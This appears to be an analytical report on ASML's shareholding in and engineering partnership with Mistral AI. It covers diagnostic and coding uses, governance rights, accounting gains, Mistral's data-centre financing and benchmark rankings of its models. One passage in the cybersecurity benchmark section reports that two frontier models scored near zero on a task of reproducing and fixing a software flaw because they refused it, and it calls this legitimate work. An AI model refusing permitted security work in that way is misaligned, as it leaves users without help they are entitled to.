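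Mistral could offer ASML a model adapted to its private code. A general model learns mostly from public code and hasn't been trained on ASML's functions, naming rules or hardware. If an engineer asks it for code to move a wafer, it might call a function that sounds right but doesn't exist. Post-training addresses this by continuing the model's training on a company's own material. In the simplest version, the model reads part of an ASML program and predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the model's weights when the prediction is wrong. After enough examples, the model's suggestions start to follow ASML's conventions.

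ASML describes its work with Mistral as developing customised tools trained on ASML's source code and documentation. Mistral has also placed its own engineers at ASML, according to RCR Wireless' *Mistral targets industrial AI with Stellantis deal, ASML partnership*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. These engineers adapt Mistral's models using technical data that ASML supplies.

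Fouquet said that ASML would never let its own data or its customers' data leave the company, so it needed a partner who would adapt a model on ASML's terms. That fits Mistral's practice of installing models on a customer's own computers. RCR Wireless suggests that Mistral also gains experience and "data insights" it can use to improve its other models, within agreed privacy limits. If ASML keeps to Fouquet's rule, those insights must be methods and general lessons, not the code or measurements themselves.

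ASML says that AI coding tools have brought "significant productivity gains" and that thousands of developers have them. It doesn't quantify the gains or separate Mistral's tools from Copilot. Outsiders can't judge the value of the partnership, or how much the customisation adds, without a comparison of the customised model and a good general one on the same ASML tasks. The comparison would need to count the time engineers spend correcting mistakes.

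In hardware research, AI can replace some slow simulations. To design a component of the EUV light source, engineers simulate how gas flows through it, which takes about 24 hours for each design. They can train a neural network on the results of a number of these simulations and use it to estimate the flow for new designs. ASML expects this to cut the time per design to seconds. The network is less reliable for designs unlike its training examples, so it makes sense to use it to pick the most promising designs and then run the full simulation on those.

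In June 2026 ASML reported that AI had helped its engineers explore more than 12,000 designs, but it did not specify the components. Simulating that many designs at 24 hours each would take one computer almost 33 years. The AI is a neural network that learns from physical simulations instead of text, and ASML does not credit Mistral with it.

### Diagnosing faults and planning work

When a lithography machine breaks down, the engineers at the customer's factory look for the cause first. ASML solves about 95% of problems locally and escalates the rest to specialists, who study the machine's data remotely and ask for time on the machine to test their theories. The customer loses more production with each wrong theory.

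Much of the evidence for diagnosing a fault is text, such as error logs, service records and notes on earlier repairs, so diagnosis is one of the most natural uses for a language model. It can search for past failures with the same sequence of errors, suggest the most likely causes and list checks that would distinguish between them. But a convincing wrong answer may lead an engineer to replace a working part. ASML has its engineers check AI suggestions against physical rules, and acknowledges that its newer and more complex machines, including EUV, still rely heavily on human expertise.

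Preventive maintenance means finding a problem before it stops the machine. A motor that draws slightly more current every week may be wearing out, and replacing it during a planned stop is much cheaper than waiting for it to fail. Models for this detect trends in numerical sensor data, and ASML had them years before its deal with Mistral. ASML also uses AI to detect anomalies while manufacturing its machines, according to IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*.

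To plan production, ASML has to decide which machines to build first and in what order to do the work, and one late part can delay many later steps. Optimisation software suits this better than a language model, because it can compare thousands of possible schedules against delivery dates, available parts and staff. A language model might help by reading a supplier's message about a delay and entering the new date. ASML mentions using predictive analytics for planning, logistics and demand forecasts, but doesn't connect this with Mistral.

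Revising documents is a more obvious use. More than 15,000 employees follow over 90,000 written instructions for building, installing and servicing machines, and ASML revises them twice a year. Li showed a system in which one language-model agent rewrites the steps of an instruction, another checks them, and a simple rule-based program looks for forbidden verbs. A person then reviews the result. In a feasibility study, ASML found that this took less labour and produced better instructions. This is good evidence that language models can help ASML, but it isn't evidence about Mistral's models in particular, because the slide is dated June 2025, three months before the Mistral deal, and Microsoft's chief executive had already presented the project at a conference.

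### Results so far

In a short customer story dated 24 April 2026, Mistral (2026) lists three initial uses of AI in its collaboration with ASML: agents that make software more reliable and catch problems early, analysis of large logs to find the causes of faults, and automation of technical documentation. All three mainly involve text or code. The story contains no measurements.

At ASML's shareholder meeting two days earlier, the Dutch Investors' Association asked what improvements ASML expected from the partnership. Dassen gave the example of new diagnostic tools that had cut the analysis of a wafer stage failure from over ten hours to eight minutes, according to the draft record from ASML (2026). The wafer stage carries the wafer and positions it under the light.

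That is at least 75 times faster. ASML's main EUV machine can print 220 wafers an hour, so a customer whose machine stood idle during a ten-hour analysis could lose 2,200 wafers' worth of printing. The repair still takes time, and Dassen didn't say how many failures ASML had tried this on or how often the answer was right. It's also unclear whether engineers were already getting these times in customers' factories. MarketBeat's *ASML AGM*, an automated summary of the meeting, reports Dassen as saying that the time "could be" reduced with a model developed with Mistral, while ASML's record presents the reduction as having already happened.

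ASML gave a more cautious figure in June, saying that in early pilots with Mistral, AI identified certain errors in parts of the machine more than 70% faster and matched the accuracy of engineers. This is better evidence because ASML reported accuracy and said what it was compared with. It also suggests that eight minutes was an unusually good case, since a 70% cut would reduce ten hours to three. ASML didn't say how many errors the pilots covered or how it chose them, which matters because a tool may do much better on familiar faults than on new ones.

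For mask correction, ASML completed an early validation of its first generative AI feature with a customer in January 2026, only four months after the deal. The customer's involvement makes the validation somewhat more credible, since chipmakers have their own designs and strict standards. But ASML did not name the customer or report whether the masks printed more accurately, and an early validation is well short of regular use in a factory.

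The table puts these results next to others that ASML reported for its AI work in general.

| Use | Reported result | Compared with | Mistral's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer stage diagnosis | Eight minutes | More than ten hours before | Model developed with Mistral, according to MarketBeat |
| Diagnosis of certain other errors | More than 70% faster, equal accuracy | ASML's engineers | Joint pilots |
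| Mask correction | Early validation with one customer | No figures given | Joint work |
| Electron-beam inspection | Higher throughput, no figure | Not specified | Joint work |
| EUV light source settings | More power at the wafer in early tests | Not specified | None mentioned |
| Simulation of a light source part | Seconds, as a potential result | 24 hours | None mentioned |

Every result comes from ASML itself, and none has a technical paper that would let outsiders check the method. The diagnosis figures are encouraging, especially since diagnosis suits language models well, but they describe only pilots and a single example. Nothing in the table shows that a machine prints more accurately because of Mistral.

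Dassen told shareholders in April that ASML would give more detail in a later quarterly update, according to MarketBeat. The July interview on the second-quarter results didn't mention Mistral. In the results call transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), Dassen said Mistral had added €500 million to ASML's third-quarter net income of €5 billion, but that gain came from revaluing the shares ASML had bought in 2025.

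## What ASML's shareholding gives it

That €500 million came from owning part of Mistral and did not depend on ASML's engineers using Mistral's models. The shares also brought ASML a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee and, ASML believes, a closer partnership than a contract alone could provide. The shares give ASML much less power over Mistral than "top shareholder" suggests.

### Influence without control

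ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11%, but the other shareholders could together outvote it. A small stake can bring control at some listed companies, where thousands of minor shareholders never vote. That is less likely at Mistral, because its other owners include its founders and professional investors, who have good reason to vote.

ASML's role as lead investor ended with the Series C, and Samsung led the next round. The rights a lead investor negotiates can continue after the round closes. In large private rounds, these often include regular financial information, the right to buy shares in later rounds, and a veto over a few decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of the investor's own. A private shareholders' agreement usually contains the details. The only governance right in ASML's announcement is the committee seat.

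Dassen took that seat in addition to his job as chief financial officer. ASML describes it as "an advisory role in Mistral AI's future strategy and technology decisions". Dassen can therefore hear about Mistral's plans early and argue for models that would suit ASML, but Mistral can ignore his advice.

Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a type of French company whose shareholders write most of the governance rules, so the committee's name doesn't show how much power it has. Such a company must have a president but doesn't need a board of directors. At some French start-ups a strategic committee has to approve the budget or large purchases, and at others it only gives opinions. ASML's use of the word "advisory" suggests that Mistral's committee only gives opinions. Even if it had approval powers, Dassen would be one of several members.

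Control over a company's decisions depends on votes, which may not match shares. A French company of this type can give some shares more votes than others. Suppose the founders owned 30 of every 100 shares, with three votes per share, and all other shares had one vote each. The founders would have 90 of 160 votes, or 56%, and could outvote everyone else together. ASML's 11 shares would carry just under 7% of the votes. If every share had one vote, the founders would have only 30% and would need other shareholders' support to win a vote.

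These numbers are invented, since ASML's announcement gives its percentage of the shares but not how the votes are divided. Mistral's statement that the round reaffirmed its independence is consistent with founder control but doesn't establish it, because a company can reasonably call itself independent whenever no single investor has a majority.

ASML can't use its shares to order Mistral's engineers onto a project or to stop Mistral from working for Nikon, a rival maker of lithography machines. It would need a clause in the collaboration agreement to do either, and the announcement mentions no exclusivity.

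### Why ASML bought shares

ASML's public statements amount to a four-step argument: AI matters to its products, it needs an outside partner, Mistral is the right partner, and a shareholding secures more than a supply contract would. Only the last step is about shares, as the first three could equally justify a large software order.

A month after the deal, ASML (2025) said the partnership would let it build AI into its whole range of lithography products. It said this would improve the machines and raise its customers' yield, the proportion of chips that work. A sceptic could object that much of the AI in these machines consists of small numerical models that ASML already knew how to build. But ASML also wants AI to speed up its engineers, and the potential savings there are large. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. If AI made that work 5% more productive, the gain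 would be worth about €235 million a year, which would add up to the price of the Mistral shares in about five and a half years. However, ASML would get the same gain if it were an ordinary customer with no shares.

One objection to the second step is that ASML could have spent the money on its own AI teams. The shares cost the equivalent of 28% of its 2025 research budget. This comparison makes the deal look more expensive than it was, because ASML may be able to recover money by selling the shares, which it can't do with research salaries. ASML also didn't cut research to buy the shares, and it reported that its research costs rose by 9.2% that year.

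Dassen answered that ASML could not get the full benefit of AI without outside partners. This is persuasive for large language models, because training one takes specialists and a lot of computing power. Mistral can spread those costs over many customers, while ASML would have to bear them alone.

It is harder to show that the partner had to be Mistral. ASML could have bought models from several suppliers and switched whenever a better one appeared. It was already doing some of this with GitHub Copilot. Owning part of Mistral could make ASML slower to switch to a better supplier.

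In reply, ASML cited confidentiality and fit. Fouquet wanted a partner that would adapt a model without taking data out of the company, and Dassen thought Mistral's teams understood how ASML's engineers worked. ASML could also have kept its data in-house by downloading another developer's open-weight model and running it on its own computers, but the download wouldn't have included a team of engineers to adapt it. Dassen wrote that ASML had looked at "potential partners, including Mistral AI", but he didn't name the others or explain how they compared.

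Some observers saw a European motive in the choice. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML partners with Mistral AI*, called the deal another ASML venture to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. As an earlier example, he cited the €100 million that Smart Photonics, a Dutch maker of chips that work with light, raised in 2023 with help from ASML, the chipmaker NXP and the manufacturer VDL Groep. If ASML wanted a European developer of large language models, Mistral was the obvious candidate. But ASML's case for the deal is commercial, and Mistral was a less obvious choice on commercial grounds alone.

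### Shares or a contract?

ASML and Mistral can agree on a price for existing software, but they can't write a contract that specifies in advance every useful thing their joint research might produce. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and the case for owning shares starts from this problem.

If ASML spent two years explaining its machines to Mistral's engineers and building tools around Mistral's models, switching to another supplier would be expensive. Mistral could then raise its prices or move its best people to another client. This is the hold-up problem, and one classic solution is for the customer to buy the supplier.

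An 11% stake does little to protect ASML as a customer. If Mistral overcharged it by €50 million a year and all of that became profit, ASML's share would be about €5.5 million. It would still lose about €44.5 million a year, to the benefit of Mistral's other shareholders. ASML would do better to negotiate a price ceiling, a team of engineers reserved for its projects, and the right to keep using its customised models if Mistral closed or changed owners. A court can enforce those terms, whereas Mistral does not have to follow advice from its Strategic Committee.

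The shares do more to reward ASML for what it teaches Mistral. Fouquet expected the collaboration to make Mistral more valuable, for instance by helping it win other industrial clients. If the collaboration added €1 billion to Mistral's value, ASML would gain about €110 million. A contract could promise royalties instead, but the two companies would probably argue over which later sales ASML had contributed to.

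The money also helped keep the supplier in business. Developing AI models is expensive, and ASML provided about three quarters of the round. But Mistral had been in advanced talks with MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, so it could probably have found the capital elsewhere.

This is a reasonable case for owning some shares, but a weaker one for spending €1.3 billion on them. A stake a fifth of the size would have given Mistral's managers a reason to keep ASML happy and might still have come with an advisory seat. The size makes more sense if ASML also expected a good financial return or wanted to support a European AI company. The return has been good so far, but that doesn't show that the engineering work required a shareholding. ASML lists the investment's expected benefits among its forward-looking statements, which it warns investors may turn out to be wrong.

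### Two earlier arrangements

ASML had combined shareholdings with research before, once as the company selling shares and once as the buyer.

| | Customer programme, 2012 | Carl Zeiss SMT, 2016 | Mistral, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Intel, TSMC and Samsung | ASML | ASML |
| Stake | 23% of ASML in total | 24.9% of Zeiss SMT | about 11% of Mistral |
| Price of the shares | about €3.9 billion | €1 billion | €1.3 billion |
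| Separate research money | about €1.4 billion over five years | €220 million over about six years | no amount announced |
| Influence | no votes except in special cases | minority shareholder | advisory seat |

In 2012 ASML needed to speed up two expensive projects, EUV lithography and machines for larger, 450-millimetre wafers. Its customers wanted the results but could not buy them yet. Intel agreed to take 15% of ASML, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%, and all three promised money for research.

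The three companies' research contributions paid for the work, and ASML passed the proceeds of the share sale on to its other shareholders. The shares were meant to let the three companies profit if the research succeeded. Without the shares, they would have been paying for machines that ASML could also sell to competitors who had contributed nothing. Fouquet makes a similar argument for owning part of Mistral.

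The industry shelved 450-millimetre wafers, but EUV became essential for advanced chips. Intel, TSMC and Samsung later sold their ASML shares but remained customers, so the working relationships didn't depend on keeping the shares.

The Zeiss deal is closer to the Mistral one because in both ASML was a customer buying part of a supplier. Zeiss SMT makes the optics for ASML's lithography machines. For the next generation of EUV, ASML wanted to raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which would make the smallest printable structure 40% smaller if nothing else changed. The higher aperture required much larger mirrors and new equipment to make and measure them. Besides paying for the shares and research, ASML agreed to support about €540 million of capital spending and other supply-chain investments at Zeiss.

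ASML and Zeiss both faced a severe hold-up problem. ASML had no other supplier for these optics, and Zeiss would be building specialised facilities for one customer. Even so, ASML did not take control. Changing the articles of a German limited company normally requires three quarters of the votes, so a shareholder with more than 25% can block a change. ASML's stake was just below that level. ASML recorded sales of four of the new machines in 2025, up from two in 2024.

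The Zeiss investment shows that ASML can work closely with a supplier for years without controlling it. It does less to justify the price of the Mistral stake, because Mistral has many customers and ASML can get language models from other companies. The Zeiss money was also tied to a specific machine, while the Mistral announcement names no product that the partners must deliver.

### When owners are also customers and suppliers

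ASML should want low prices as a Mistral customer, but as a shareholder it gains when Mistral's revenue rises, including revenue from ASML itself. In the Series C, investors valued Mistral at 39 times its annual recurring revenue. If they applied that multiple to another €10 million a year from ASML, Mistral's valuation would rise by €390 million and the value of ASML's stake by about €43 million.

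ASML wouldn't receive that €43 million in cash, and a careful investor would give less weight to revenue from a shareholder than to revenue from an unconnected customer. The size of ASML's fees still matters, because if they were a large part of Mistral's sales, Mistral's growth would be weaker evidence that other companies wanted its products. The conflict could also lead Mistral to give ASML an unusually good price, and Mistral's other shareholders would bear most of the cost.

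Dassen's position is awkward because he advises Mistral on strategy and, as ASML's chief financial officer, is responsible for how ASML accounts for its Mistral shares. His finance team also monitors ASML's efficiency projects, including those that use AI. His knowledge of both companies can be useful, but someone else at ASML should judge whether Mistral's tools are worth their price. Outside auditors check the accounts, but they don't assess whether a coding assistant from one of Mistral's rivals would have been better.

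Nvidia's conflict is different because it sells to Mistral. When a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, critics call it circular financing. Suppose Nvidia invested €100 million and Mistral used it all to buy Nvidia's processors. Nvidia would get its cash back as sales and still own the shares, so its real cost would be what it spent making the processors. The danger is that such sales look like ordinary demand even though the seller funded them.

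This effect was limited in the Series C. Investors other than ASML contributed about €400 million in total, so Nvidia can't have financed more than that. If Mistral spent ASML's money on Nvidia processors, Nvidia gained a sale that it hadn't funded. A little of that money may eventually reach ASML, since TSMC uses ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips, but the amount would be tiny next to ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion.

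Samsung, which invested in Mistral in September 2026, buys ASML's machines and competes with other chipmakers that need them. In October, ASML said that its planned production would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. A competitor might therefore wonder whether backing Mistral will help Samsung get machines sooner. The announced terms give no sign of this, and favouring Samsung would risk angering ASML's other large customers. The 2012 programme is somewhat reassuring, since ASML kept supplying rival chipmakers while three of its customers owned its shares.

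### Keeping chipmakers' secrets apart

Competing chipmakers already have to trust ASML with sensitive information. A mask pattern can reveal part of a chip's design, and measurements from a machine can show how well a factory is running.

A language model adds a risk because it can memorise parts of its training data. Suppose ASML trained one model on repair records from both Samsung and TSMC. An engineer helping Samsung might ask about a fault and get an answer containing a detail from a TSMC factory. Deleting the original record might not remove that detail from the model's weights.

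Fouquet's rule that data must not leave ASML protects against a different leak, from ASML to Mistral and its other clients. It also limits the risk from Samsung's shareholding. Owning shares doesn't normally entitle an investor to see a client's files, and Mistral can't pass on files it doesn't have. But Mistral's engineers work at ASML and may remember what they learn there, so ASML also needs confidentiality agreements and limits on what each engineer can see.

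To prevent leaks between its customers, ASML has to keep their data separate inside the system. The safest arrangement is to train the shared model only on ASML's code and manuals. When an engineer asks about a particular machine, the software can search the records that engineer is allowed to read and give the model the relevant ones for that answer only. The records don't change the model's weights, so they can't appear later in an answer for someone else. If a customer's data has to be used for training, ASML can make a separate copy of the model for that customer. This costs more, and each copy isn't trained on other customers' data, which is a real loss when a rare fault appears in several factories.

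### How the shares appear in the accounts

Buying the shares had no immediate effect on ASML's profit, because ASML exchanged €1,302.2 million of cash for an asset that it recorded at the same value. If ASML had spent the money on research instead, its 2025 income before taxes would have been about 11% lower. The purchase didn't reduce its reported free cash flow either, since that measure excludes spending on shares in other companies.

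How ASML accounts for a minority stake depends partly on its size. ASML publishes one annual report under US rules and another under the international standards that the European Union has adopted. Under both, an owner with a stake of 20% or more is normally presumed to have significant influence, and it then records its share of the other company's profit or loss. ASML uses this approach, called the equity method, for its 24.9% of Zeiss SMT. ASML's profit from equity-method investments was €216.7 million in 2025.

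A company with an 11% stake and an advisory seat would normally account for the shares as an ordinary investment. Its accounts would then reflect the value of the shares rather than 11% of Mistral's profits or losses each year.

US rules allow a company to keep unlisted shares at their purchase price until they lose value or someone buys similar shares in the same company. A new funding round can therefore trigger a gain. The company must adjust for differences between the old and new shares, such as who gets money back first. EU rules require an estimate of fair value at every reporting date, even without a new round. Changes in value normally go into profit, but when a company buys the shares, it can choose to record later changes directly in equity, the owners' part of the balance sheet. A gain then never appears in profit, even if the company sells the shares.

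ASML's third quarter ended on 27 September 2026, less than three weeks after Mistral announced its Series D. The €500 million gain that Dassen described on the results call fits this timing, but it is smaller than the roughly €700 million implied by the Series D valuation. The difference may reflect an adjustment for the newer shares' better rights, or other shares that Mistral issued during the year, which would make each existing share worth less. An increase of about 11% in the number of shares before the Series D would account for the whole difference.

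The gain also helps explain ASML's high third-quarter profit. Sales of €11.66 billion at a gross margin of 57.5% leave €6.7 billion after production costs. Subtracting €1.5 billion for research and administration, the level ASML had forecast for the first quarter, and then 17% for tax gives about €4.3 billion, but ASML reported €4.96 billion. For the second quarter, when sales were €9.3 billion and the margin was 54.0% (ASML, 2026), the same calculation gives €2.94 billion, almost exactly the €2.92 billion reported. The Mistral gain therefore accounts for most of the third-quarter difference.

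Much of the news coverage left out that €500 million of ASML's third-quarter profit came from Mistral's higher share price. trend.at's *Chip-Ausrüster ASML mit Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reported that profit was well above market expectations and relayed Fouquet's accurate but incomplete explanation that upgrades to existing machines had sold surprisingly well. Without the Mistral gain, ASML would have earned about €4.5 billion, still more than twice the €2.1 billion that *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives for a year earlier.

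The gain brought in no cash, and ASML can't count on another one each quarter. If Mistral later sells similar shares at a lower price, ASML will have to record a loss.

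## What Mistral did with the capital

In the announcement published by Caisse des Dépôts, Mistral said the Series C would fund research to "keep pushing the frontier of AI", but gave no budget. Over the following year Mistral also borrowed money, signed up customers and raised the Series D, so outsiders can't trace ASML's money to particular purchases. Mistral's announcements and releases after the round are public, however, and most of the money they involved was for computing.

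### What AI computing costs

AI developers train their models on accelerators, mostly Nvidia's GPUs, which do huge numbers of multiplications at once. They also need accelerators for inference, which means running the finished model for customers. The chips sit in data centres, which are buildings with heavy-duty power supplies and cooling. Companies usually give a data centre's size in megawatts, because the power supply limits how many chips it can run.

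Mistral trained Large 4, its newest flagship model, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, puts the cluster at 10 megawatts, which works out to roughly 2.6 kilowatts per chip.

For the price, the best guide is a data centre that Mistral is planning in Sweden. It will cost €1.2 billion, according to Verdict's *Mistral AI to invest $1.4bn in Sweden data centre*, and AI Directory gives its capacity as 23 megawatts. At that price, the Series C would have bought:

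€1.2 billion / 23 MW = €52 million per MW

€1.7 billion / €52 million = 33 MW

33 MW / 2.6 kW = about 12,500 chips

The 23-megawatt figure is the least reliable number here. It comes from AI Directory, a minor site that says the data centre will open in the second quarter of 2026, while other reports say 2027. If the true capacity were 30 megawatts, the same money would buy about 16,000 chips.

This estimate can be checked against Mistral's 2026 loan for its data centre near Paris. Banks lent $830 million for 13,800 chips, or about $60,000 (€51,000) each. At that rate, €1.7 billion would buy about 33,000 chips. This is an upper limit, because the loan may not have covered the full cost of the chips, let alone the building. The Swedish price may also include newer chips or several years of operation.

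The other costs are small by comparison. The table uses the Swedish price and assumes that chips last five years.

| Cost | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 chips with their building and power supply | €52 million per MW | €1.7 billion |
| Electricity to run them | €80 per megawatt-hour | €23 million a year |
| One training run like Large 4's | 3,800 chips for two months | €17 million |
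| 300 researchers | €300,000 each | €90 million a year |

The two months and the research team's size come from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The salaries and the electricity price are guesses.

The €17 million, 1% of the Series C, covers only the training run that produced the model. Researchers also use the chips for experiments, many of which fail, and to train the model further. Mistral needs chips to serve customers too, and more as its sales grow.

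### Borrowing against chips

On 30 March 2026, The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* relayed a Reuters report that Mistral had borrowed $830 million to buy chips for a data centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The article called this Mistral's first debt financing, although the Series B had already included €132 million of debt. The lenders were six commercial banks and Bpifrance, which is also a Mistral shareholder. Gide, Mistral's law firm for the loan, lists it as two amounts, about $720 million and €94 million.

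Raising the same €710 million by selling shares at the Series C price would have given new investors 5.7% of Mistral and diluted the existing owners, cutting ASML's stake from 11.1% to about 10.5%. A loan doesn't change those stakes, but Mistral has to repay it even if its models sell badly.

The banks' lawyers, Linklaters, describe the loan as the first limited recourse financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe. "Limited recourse" means that if Mistral can't pay, the lenders can take the project's assets and income but have only restricted claims on the rest of the company. The lenders therefore care mostly about whether the project's chips will earn enough to repay the loan.

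The companies did not publish the loan's interest rate or length. If it ran for five years at 7%, Mistral would owe about €173 million a year, or €1.43 per chip per hour. If customers used the chips only 60% of the time, Mistral would have to earn €2.39 per hour of use to cover the loan, before paying for electricity and staff. The lenders also face the risk that the chips lose value quickly, because Nvidia releases better ones every year or two.

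Contracts with customers reduce both risks. Gide mentions that Mistral will make capacity at the site available to Nvidia, so the company that sold the chips will also use some of them. Having a customer as rich as Nvidia reassures banks.

Research is much harder to borrow against than rentable chips, because a bank has nothing to seize if a training run produces a disappointing model. Shareholders accept that risk in return for a share of any success. It therefore makes sense for Mistral to finance research by selling shares and to finance chips partly with debt. Lenders are also more willing to finance a company that has recently raised €1.7 billion.

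### Capacity announced and capacity running

Mistral announced the Swedish project on 11 February, seven weeks before the loan (Capacity, *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter launch Sweden AI data centre project*, 2026). The Swedish firm EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the site in Borlänge. Two more partnerships followed in the summer.

| Announced in 2026 | Project | Money | Capacity | Timing |
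|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Borlänge, Sweden | €1.2 billion | 23 MW, according to AI Directory | Opening in 2027 |
| 30 March | Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | $830 million loan | 13,800 chips, bringing Mistral's total to 44 MW | Due in the second quarter of 2026 |
| 21 July | Microsoft agreement | "Multibillion dollar" | Thousands of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips | Not announced |
| 24 August | HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Hundreds of millions of euros | Not announced | Mistral will "explore" using HUMAIN's data centres |

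The Microsoft agreement is probably the largest. Microsoft will spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, according to Dastin's Reuters report, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, and Microsoft will sell more of Mistral's models. Microsoft was already a Mistral shareholder, but its president, Brad Smith, said the deal included no new stake. Mensch declined to give specifics.

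Microsoft is mainly a customer of Mistral. *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, describes a deal for Microsoft to use Mistral's infrastructure. This is clearer than "fund", which could suggest that Microsoft is paying for Mistral's research. Microsoft's payments can help Mistral build data centres, but Mistral can't train its next model on a chip while Microsoft is using it. According to the joint statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, the new chips will provide a shared platform for training and inference, but the statement doesn't specify how the companies will divide them.

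Mistral is looking for similar commitments from other companies. In early August it introduced European Compute Units, which Mistral (2026) describes as a way to pool businesses' long-term commitments to get new capacity built. Multi-year contracts to buy computing should make it easier to borrow for the next data centre.

Large 4 is the strongest evidence of how much of this capacity is running. Mistral trained it on 3,800 chips in its own data centres and offered the public preview on the same machines, so at least 10 megawatts were working by October 2026. The full 44 megawatts may well have been running too, since the second quarter was long over and Mistral presumably uses other chips for customers. But the 44-megawatt figure comes from Linklaters' description of the project before it opened, and the Large 4 announcement doesn't confirm it. The Swedish site isn't open yet.

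Mistral's targets are much higher: 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) by 2030. At the Swedish price, going from 44 to 200 megawatts would cost about €8 billion, more than the Series C, the loan and the Series D combined (€5.4 billion). Reaching a gigawatt would cost about €50 billion. Share sales on the scale of the Series C won't be enough, but Mistral can avoid paying the full amount upfront by renting buildings and borrowing against contracts like Microsoft's.

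### The models since September 2025

Mistral released four main general-purpose language models in the fourteen months after the round. The version numbers listed in ChangeRadar's *Mistral* show the release months of the first three.

| Model | Release | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion parameters, trained on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | The cheapest of the four to run |
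| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Available through Microsoft since July |
| Large 4 | Preview 6 October 2026, weights 29 October | 1 trillion parameters, 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips |

Training Large 4 took about two months, so Mistral must have started before it announced the Series D on 8 September. The Series C and the loan are therefore more likely than the Series D to have paid for the training.

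Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters are divided into groups, and for each piece of text it uses 4 of 128 groups plus one that is always active (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). That amounts to 49 billion active parameters, so Large 4 needs far less computing than a trillion-parameter model that uses all of them. But all trillion parameters must still be stored, which takes a terabyte of memory at one byte each, so a customer who wants to run the model privately needs several of the largest GPUs just to hold it.

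### Where the models rank

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs many developers' models through the same evaluations and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, with nine evaluations and equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In the table, the scores for American leaders are from November and come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Mistral's scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, and the rest are from October.

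| Model | Developer | Weights released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | No | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | No | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Not by 27 October | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Yes | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Yes | 32 |
| Large 4 | Mistral | Yes | 26 |
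| Medium 3.5 | Mistral | Yes | 5 |
| Small 4 | Mistral | Yes | 4 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above all of these. Large 4 is much better than Medium 3.5, which is only six months older, but its score is less than half that of the best closed models. It also scores below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Maier calls it the strongest open-weight model from outside China and "mid-pack overall".

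Older reports give Large 4 a higher score. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) puts the preview at 38 on the previous version of the index, behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The same preview scores 25 on version 5, which is a harder test, so the lower score doesn't mean the model got worse.

The index also doesn't fully cover what Mistral says Large 4 is good at. Mistral trained the model on more than 160 languages and highlights its ability to locate objects in images. Raschka (2026) points out that version 5 of the index consists mainly of English text tasks and isn't a complete test of other languages or images. In Raschka's breakdown, Large 4 does best in knowledge work (41) and worst in science (13).

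Mistral makes its strongest claims about coding. After the preview, it gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets feedback and learns to favour the approaches that work. According to Mistral, this raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. GLM-5.3 scored 40%, and the American open-weight models in the comparison scored 6% or less. The extra training improved the model's general ability much less, raising its score on the whole index by one point.

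Mistral's lead over the Chinese models also depends on who runs the test. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, Mistral lists Large 4 first among open-weight models at 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had published 28% for the same DeepSeek model, using its own testing software. It also gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 67% on Terminal-Bench, well above Large 4, although Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights.

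Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index puts Large 4 at 51%, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%), although Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Fortune that it was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on one part of the index, which involves reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero there because they refused the task. This matters to a security team whose supplier's model keeps refusing legitimate work, but it doesn't show that Large 4 is more skilled than those two models.

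### Can Mistral keep up on less computing?

Mistral argues that a model can be worth buying even without the highest score if it is efficient and customers can adapt it to their work and run it on their own computers.

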